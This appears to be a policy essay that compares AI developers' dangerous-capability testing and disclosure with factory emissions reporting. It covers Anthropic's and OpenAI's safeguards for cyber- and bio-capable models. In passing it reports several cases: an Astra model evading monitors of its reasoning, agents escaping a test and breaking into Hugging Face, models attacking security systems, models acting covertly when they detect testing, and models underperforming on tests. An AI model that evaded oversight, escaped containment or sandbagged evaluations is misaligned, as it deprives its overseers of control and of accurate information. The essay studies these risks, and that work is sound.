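| Virology questions with images | Human experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
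| Safeguards at release | | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Opus 4's uplift was on the acceptable side of the line, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. This was reasonable with such small groups. If the people without a model had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been:

63 ÷ 22 = 2.86

Anthropic did not base its choice of safeguards on any single test. Sonnet 4 beat the human experts on the image questions but kept Level 2 safeguards, because an older model had beaten them too and Anthropic no longer found the test informative. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one virology task, which Anthropic treated as a reason for more concern but not as proof. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Weighing all the evidence together may be the best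 way to use imperfect tests, but it means that an outsider could not have predicted Anthropic's decisions from the published thresholds.

Anthropic released both models at the same time, under the same laws and public scrutiny, but gave stronger safeguards only to the one with the more worrying results. The results therefore probably affected the decision. However, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had already begun preparing the new safeguards after finding that its previous model did not need them. It might have used them on its next flagship model whatever the trial had found.

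The safeguards included software that checks conversations in real time and blocks help with weapons, rewards for people who find ways around it, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards and might relax them if further tests showed that it didn't. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise said the company was not certain of the danger but could not rule it out.

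One of the controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems. To set the limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made it better at detecting and responding to problems. Similarly, the plants that installed systems to track their emissions found them more useful than expected. But Anthropic learned from installing a safeguard, not from testing the model.

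OpenAI took a similar step a few weeks later. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology in its own framework, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more tests and tighter security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. OpenAI too acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

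### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of such flaws within weeks.

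Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It later admitted more partners, and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

Limiting the release of Mythos Preview went well beyond the Opus 4 safeguards, because Anthropic gave up most of the customers it could have sold the model to. The company's scaling policy did not require the limit, according to a footnote in the system card. A law that only held Anthropic to that policy would have allowed it to release the model to everyone.

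Just Security points out that restricting access mainly gains time, because other companies will probably develop similar capabilities. It also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

By November 2026 Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 was generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). This arrangement lets a company act on a worrying test result without losing all of its ordinary customers, which may make it more willing to act.

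### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra, and told the public the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

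OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that came next. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In separate work with experts, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model.

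OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In its tests of attempts to get around the rules, 8.5% of requests succeeded with Astra, down from 41% with Sol. New monitors could also stop the model mid-task.

OpenAI did not delay the release further over a second finding, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that monitors check, and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on the day of the release. OpenAI argued that the problem had appeared mainly in tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer security restrictions than Sol overall. Less than a week later, Senator Blumenthal's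 office (2026) asked in a letter why OpenAI had deployed a model that it knew was better at evading oversight. Publishing the result evidently drew the senator's attention, but only after the model was on the market.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found that a model could break into well-protected systems by itself. Anthropic withheld its model from the public, while OpenAI added safeguards and released its model within a month. OpenAI may have had better safeguards by September than Anthropic had in April. Still, the test results seem to have determined only that each company would act, and its managers chose how.

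### Why the companies acted

None of these cases shows whether the developers acted out of conscience, because they expected publicity, or because of the law. The Opus 4 case comes closest to ruling out the law as a motive, because Anthropic acted about ten weeks before the European duties began and more than seven months before California's. But legislators were already considering such rules, so Anthropic may have acted in anticipation of them, as Monsanto did when it cut its emissions partly to get ahead of regulators.

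Anthropic gives several motives for its scaling policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a condition of launching a model, and credits it with pushing the company to develop better tools for blocking dangerous content. This is close to a measurement effect, except that the policy also set a target. The company also found that writing a long public report on its safeguards in May 2025 improved its understanding of the risks. But it had also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would base laws on it, which required outsiders to know what it was doing.

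The Astra case is harder still to interpret because OpenAI's delays followed a public scandal as well as an alarming test result. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. The European Commission had also gained its power to fine developers five days before OpenAI's first warning about Astra.

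After its agents attacked a real company, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard task and the chance to attack nearby security systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI might not have thought of this test without the earlier incident.

For two years of the greenhouse gas programme, plants knew their figures but the public didn't, so researchers could study the effect of private knowledge alone. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the morning after reaching it. A developer that plans to publish almost immediately is already reacting to its readers while it tests, so outsiders have almost no chance to observe that effect separately. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was private, but the company could expect to write about it later.

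### Commitments that changed as models improved

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that sets public goals and requires regular risk reports. It calls the goals nonbinding but promises to grade its progress towards them publicly. On the same day, Anthropic gave its staff access to the first version of Mythos Preview.

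The new model may not have prompted the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new policy, says the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year. It also notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones, but acknowledges that the company let people believe the commitments were firmer than that.

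Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but by the time such trials finish, newer models have overtaken the ones tested. Second, governments had done little. Third, some of the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. An executive also cited competition, saying in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

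These are serious reasons, and a bad commitment from 2023 is not worth keeping just because it is old. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many promises, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Judging by the competitive argument, voluntary promises seem to have a general weakness, because a promise to pause only makes a difference when pausing would hurt the developer, and pausing hurts most when competitors are close behind.

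A company can strengthen its safeguards while loosening its promises. An earlier critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, appeared in May 2025, just as the company was about to release Opus 4 with its new safeguards.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause almost two months after California's law took effect. The law did not prevent this because it lets developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four between September 2023 and May 2025. Frequent revisions could mean that a company is learning quickly, but they also make it harder to hold the company to its commitments.

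At least one company, Anthropic, publishes a changelog. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They also found that when a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Several companies also judge their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so if one lowers its standards, the others can do the same without breaking their own rules.

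Some companies have kept their promises about testing but been slow to publish the results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the initial release was experimental. Google may have done all the right tests in time, but people used the model during those weeks while nobody outside the company could check.

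### Whether staff can press a finding

A test result has little effect if the people who understand it can't get the company to act. Two disputes at OpenAI concern this.

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two accounts agree on who now does the work. Splitting up the work could make it harder for anyone to see all of a model's dangers together, but OpenAI still reported about a week later that Astra might be Critical.

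In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

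Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the three researchers or OpenAI is right. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose a job for giving an outside evaluator information it needs. On OpenAI's account, the case is about confidentiality, which companies have good reason to protect when their information could help an attacker. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen whichever account is true, because employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say have good reason to say less.

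California's rule on anonymous reports to a company's leaders would not settle a dispute over what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Such disputes matter more as laws and agreements begin to rely on outside auditors.

### What a mandate could add

Companies that already test voluntarily have less to gain from a duty to test. The framework scores suggest that many others still have much to do. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting measures that a competitor has already shown to be practical.

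The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about subjects that include training data, computing power, model evaluations and how people use the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

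Part of the 2025 fall comes from changes in the Index, which rewrote its questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But scores also fell at companies that had taken part the year before:

| Company | Change in score, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

New entrants cannot explain these declines, though tougher questions might explain some of them. In some cases, a company had stopped disclosing something it used to publish.

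The rise in 2024 came when the researchers asked companies to submit reports. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and some set up internal procedures for compiling their answers. An outside request can evidently produce a lot of disclosure quickly, but companies are free to stop when their priorities change. A legal duty could prevent that, at least for the facts it covers.

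Publicity seems to work mainly by making companies avoid the bottom of the ranking. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. A legal minimum would therefore have the most effect on companies that don't mind being at the bottom, provided the law covers them. California's main duties don't apply to smaller developers, and a state could struggle to enforce its rules against a developer in China.

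In the Index, companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. This doesn't show that the Code made them more open, because the Commission had published it only in July 2025 and the companies that chose to sign may already have been more transparent. The difference in scores is even weaker evidence that the Code improved their testing.

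A mandate could also make reports more timely. California's law requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, so a delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now bring a penalty. The law does less to make reports consistent. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose results for capabilities and risks but often reveal too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. The summaries could also leave out these details, which would make it hard for developers to compare their results with one another's in the way that plant managers compared published emissions.

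Current American laws do little to stop AI developers from weakening their safety frameworks. A developer can still relax a threshold just before a model crosses it, as long as it explains the change publicly. A law could close this gap by setting some thresholds itself, or by making developers wait before a weaker framework takes effect.

There is little before-and-after evidence yet on whether the laws have changed developers' conduct. The Index and the framework scores both date from 2025, so they provide a baseline for California's law but cannot show its effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed test results in 2026, but Anthropic had done the same for Opus 4 before the law applied. A better test would be to rescore the same companies on the same questions, focusing mainly on those that published little before January 2026.

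## How a dangerous capability differs from a chemical release

The case for AI disclosure laws still rests largely on what factories did, and how well that record applies to AI depends on how similar the hazards are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats a dangerous capability as something a model could do to help an attacker. Whether anyone comes to harm also depends on who uses the model, where it runs and whether filters block its answers. The TRI, by contrast, mostly counts chemicals that have already left the plant's process as waste.

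### What the hazard is worth

The plant with the solvent leak acted because it was losing solvent it had paid for, but a developer that discovers a dangerous capability has not found any waste. A model that can find unknown flaws in a web browser is useful to attackers, but also to the people who maintain the browser, and it uses much of the same skill to fix ordinary code for customers. So a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected is often also worth more than expected. AI developers therefore lack the savings that explain part of the measurement effect in factories, and some results might make managers more eager to release a model.

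However, a developer can reduce the danger without removing the ability. It can filter requests, monitor what the model does, or sell the unrestricted version only to customers it has checked. Suppose that a new model will earn $400 million. The company can add a filter that prevents 80% of serious misuse, costs $8 million to run and wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate work. The filter costs:

0.03 × $400 million + $8 million = $20 million

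Managers who expect misuse to cost the company $5 million, in lawsuits and lost customers, won't add the filter, because it would save only $4 million. If tests convince them that misuse would cost $50 million, they will add it, because it would save $40 million. They still wouldn't withhold the model, which would cost $400 million. A test result can therefore change what managers do when a cheap safeguard is available. But if the filter wrongly blocked more than 8% of legitimate work, they would do nothing at either estimate.

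The company's calculation also leaves out harm to people who can't make it pay, which could be most of the harm from a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) warns that companies may invest too little in safety for this reason. Factories' calculations similarly left out harm to neighbours who couldn't make them pay.

Real filters do block legitimate work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer restrictions, scored between 84% and 93% on a programming benchmark. The filters on Fable 5, the general version, blocked the benchmark's tasks. Customers who needed to do similar work would have had to qualify for Mythos or use another model. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept strong filters on their most capable public models, so blocking some legitimate work seems tolerable,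 at least for companies with few comparable competitors.

Filters protect much less when users can alter the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that Google let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on whatever data they liked, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. A developer that lets anyone download its model gives up all control over how it is used, so a bad test result leaves the developer few options between releasing the model and withholding it.

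A developer may also be able to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering kept a model from learning about biological threats. This is the nearest thing in AI to a factory switching to a safer solvent. Filtering probably works less well for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

### What a test can miss

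A plant's purchase and shipping records set an upper limit on how much solvent it can have lost. Testers have no such limit for an AI model's abilities. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have been tested well enough to show it. A test therefore shows only the minimum a model can do.

This makes bad news more reliable than good news. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A weak test would find the ability 40% of the time if it existed, a strong test would find it 90% of the time, and neither gives false alarms. If the weak test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is:

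0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%

If the strong test finds nothing, the chance is:

0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%

A company that wants safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous capability is above 10% should still add them after the weak test, because the chance is still above that level. If its managers treat the weak test as a strong one, they will leave the safeguards off, and the company would have done better not to test. The solvent plant that switched off its recovery unit, by contrast, had an accurate figure.

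According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a reassuring test result means little unless the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous model could do, and drawn out everything the model is capable of. Testers call this last step "elicitation".

Recent evidence suggests that elicitation often fails to show all that a model can do. Testers usually limit how much text a model may process while it works. When McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits well above the usual level in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on two hard benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in expert knowledge. The mathematics set had only 12 problems, so the gain there amounts to one or two problems. Scores on software engineering tests hardly changed.

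The results for hacking are more worrying. All ten models that attempted a set of hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit, so nobody knows how well they would have done with a higher one. Newer models also tended to score higher when given a large allowance, so a fixed limit may understate the ability of each generation by more than the last. A well-funded attacker could spend more on a model than the company's testers did.

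Unlike a solvent, a model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases, though this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that show a clearer effect. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Those experiments concern behaviour rather than capability, but Bengio and colleagues cite others in which models did worse on tests than they could have.

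A test also stops showing which models are more capable once several of them get nearly every question right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of this saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. TRI forms never had this problem because they report releases in pounds, which have no maximum. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse requests, it scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, so the score was hard to interpret.

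One partial remedy is to look at how models solve easy problems, not just whether they solve them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* had an AI judge compare pairs of correct solutions, then used the comparisons to predict how new models would do on harder problems. The squared errors were about a fifth as large as those from assuming that each new model would match the average of the previous half-year's models. But such judges underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A warning would have been especially useful then, because those models were a large jump in ability. The judge also did worse in most subjects when it couldn't see the models' written reasoning. Companies often withhold that reasoning, so developers could use this method more easily than outsiders.

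Barnett and Thiergart would make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if they can't. Halting goes beyond disclosure, but a disclosure mandate could easily include the rest. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of allowances, which would show whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

Factories' figures were inexact too, and managers acted on estimates that could be off by a factor of ten. Anthropic likewise strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4 because of tests that it considered inconclusive. AI tests can also overstate the danger, since a model may use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. That error usually costs money, whereas a test that understates the danger can leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

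### Comparing one developer with another

Every plant reported in pounds per year, so Monsanto could promise to cut its air emissions by 90% and outsiders could check its progress. AI developers have no common unit for dangerous capabilities, and even when they use the same test, they may run it differently.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used a version of the same virology test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had o3 pick one right answer to each question, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder format that required picking every right answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A manager who saw only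 the first pair of scores could have concluded that the danger had not grown.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder format.)

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would make such problems easier to spot. The standard lists 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain, including which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, which safeguards were active during the test, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how human experts performed. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to a trusted outside body and publish that body's confirmation.

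Reed and colleagues compared the three reports against 23 criteria and found that 16 were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. A company could therefore improve its reports considerably just by copying its competitors. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, no company gave a sample question or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could score well by fully describing a weak test, though readers could still see that it was weak. The standard might also strengthen the measurement effect, because a team that has written down in advance what result would rule out a danger will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome one.

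Developers also differ in whether they test a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argue that they should report both results. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards, and testing with them shows what an ordinary user could get from it.

| Result without safeguards | Result with safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
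|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to release, even for download |
| No dangerous ability found | Complies | May be safe for now, but more capable models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses | May be safe to offer through the company's own service, but not for download |
| Dangerous ability found | Complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

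A TRI form similarly distinguishes how much of a chemical the plant keeps on site from how much it releases. The gas at Bhopal was in storage until the night it escaped, so a form covering only routine releases would not have included it.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published detailed results of both kinds for o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but had not said how often that version refused, and Google had tested for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

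Paired results would also give managers a number closer to a chemical release figure. They can set a target for lowering the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards, which OpenAI measured at 8.5% for Astra. They won't set targets for lowering capability scores, because developers want those to rise.

Comparing such figures between companies is harder. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format. A 10-point gap between two companies could therefore come entirely from differences in test format. A company that keeps its own method fixed avoids most of this problem, so internal targets may be practical well before developers can use each other's figures, as industrial plants apparently did with greenhouse gases.

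### Models that companies use before release

A plant reports every year, whether or not it has a new product, but AI developers mostly report when they release a model. By then, their staff may have been using it for weeks or months to write code and do research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a model used internally could manipulate safety research, insert hidden flaws into software or corrupt its successor's training data.

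A report tied to release also comes when decisions are hard to influence. By then the company has paid to train the model, and its staff are hurrying to meet a launch date. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often test under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. Union Carbide, by contrast, could add waste reduction to projects while its engineers were still drawing the plans. A tester who finds a problem a week before launch can probably affect only the safeguards and the launch date.

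Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal use every 90 days or whenever it changes significantly, whichever comes first. The 90-day rule would not be enough by itself. Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April, 42 days later, so a quarterly report could have come out after the system card. A rule based only on significant changes would leave the company to decide what counts as significant.

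If companies can't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its systems for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

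The answer to the last question is a percentage that a company could track over time. To calculate it, some companies may have to count something they have never counted, as many factories had to for the TRI.

Outsiders would struggle to check a developer's answers because they can't use a model that exists only inside the company. METR has begun to do such checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of these risks across several companies. In separate work, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which suggests that even a company that tests heavily can learn from an outsider.

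Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies may examine themselves less closely if they must publish what they find. In the economists' models, a duty to disclose without a duty to measure discouraged testing for the same reason. Confidential reports, like the quarterly summaries that California and New York require, should reduce this problem, but they lose any effect that publication would have.

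### When a dangerous result is good publicity

Manufacturers don't advertise being their state's largest source of dioxins. But in the abstract of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic advertises a "striking leap" in the benchmark scores of a model it considered too risky for general release. Investors and customers may treat even a sincere warning about a model's power as a reason to invest in the company or buy from it.

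A developer that wants to impress people with its model has a reason to elicit the model's best performance, which may improve some tests. The effect is probably stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because companies will pay for a model that finds software flaws, while no legitimate customer wants one that can plan an epidemic.

Competitors' reactions could be a bigger problem. A plant manager who learns that a rival wastes less will naturally try to cut waste, but news that a rival's model is more capable naturally pushes an AI developer to hurry. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company could set off such a race by revealing that it had moved computing power into internal research.

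So it matters which figures a law makes public. Results on safeguards give competitors something worth copying. Details about capabilities and computing power may be better disclosed only to regulators, or published as rounded summaries, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Some facts about capabilities still have to be made public, because software makers can't prepare for attacks they don't know are possible.

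Companies may also try to make their models look safer than they are. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. An AI developer could similarly publish only the results from tests run with safeguards on. It could also train a model to fail the particular questions in a test while leaving the underlying ability intact, much as a plant can fall below a reporting threshold without becoming much cleaner. Outside evaluators can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them often.

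### Harm that leaves no time to correct

Under the TRI, a plant that overlooked a leak one year could find it the next, and a late repair was still worth making because much of the harm from routine releases builds up slowly. But an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid could do most of its damage before the developer's next report was due.

Measurement therefore has to influence an AI developer before the model reaches people who could misuse it, and sometimes before its own staff use it widely. Releasing a model for download leaves the least room for error because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, the developer often can't undo it.

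Developers test for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and add safeguards when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is reliable, because the weaker abilities might not come first, or might come too late to give much warning. They also say that forecasters may see too few generations of models before a dangerous one to establish a good record. The people who run chemical plants, in contrast, have had a new figure to learn from every year since 1987.

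OpenAI's experience with Astra was more encouraging than this argument might suggest, because the company recognised the danger before release. But Astra was much better at exploiting software flaws than its immediate predecessor, so a developer may get only one model's warning. Developers would be prudent to prepare safeguards for what the next model might do as well as for what the current one has done.

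### What AI developers and factories have in common

Factory owners and AI developers both produce the figures that outsiders use to judge them, and know far more than those outsiders do. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Independent researchers can rarely repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A factory's neighbour could at least sample the air, whereas a researcher can question a public model but usually can't get the version without safeguards.

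Few people read reports on chemical releases or AI capabilities. Most Americans had never heard of the TRI, and a virology score means little to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. If AI reports change companies, they will probably do so through a few regulators, journalists and competitors, or through what the companies themselves learn.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws that make developers describe their training data, including California's AB 2013. The first is a "specification gap" between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. People who want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data need a way to look themselves up, but AB 2013 requires only a general description of the data. The same criticism applies to a law meant to reveal dangerous abilities if it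 accepts a summary of whatever tests the company chose to run.

The second is an "enforcement gap", which they illustrate with food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators stopped doing such checks. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to a specific agency, and violations carry penalties of at most $2,500 each under California law. SB 53's penalties are much larger.

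Claims about capabilities are also easier to check than claims about data. A regulator with access to a model can test it for an ability its developer says it lacks, but can't find out by questioning it whether people agreed to the use of their data. If the model succeeded even once, that would disprove the developer's claim. The model could fail a test and still have the ability, so regulators would still need good tests.

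The third fallacy is an "impact gap" between disclosing information and changing what companies do. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers will understand the disclosures, have better products to switch to, or put the right kind of pressure on developers. These doubts apply equally to customers who read about dangerous capabilities. If every leading model can help an attacker, customers have no safer one to choose.

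The argument is much weaker against the measurement effect, because that effect doesn't depend on consumers. Describing training data mostly means writing down choices the developer has already made, though compiling the list might turn up a few surprises. When a developer tests a new model, however, it learns something it could not have known beforehand, and it can act on the result before any customer hears about it.

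Shen and colleagues also describe how more products began to list sesame as an ingredient after American food companies had to label it as an allergen, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. AI developers could similarly declare that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability in any of their models, which would protect them legally and let them avoid thorough testing. Under most companies' own frameworks, such a declaration is burdensome because it leads to stronger safeguards. A law that accepted the declaration without requiring safeguards would remove almost all of that burden.
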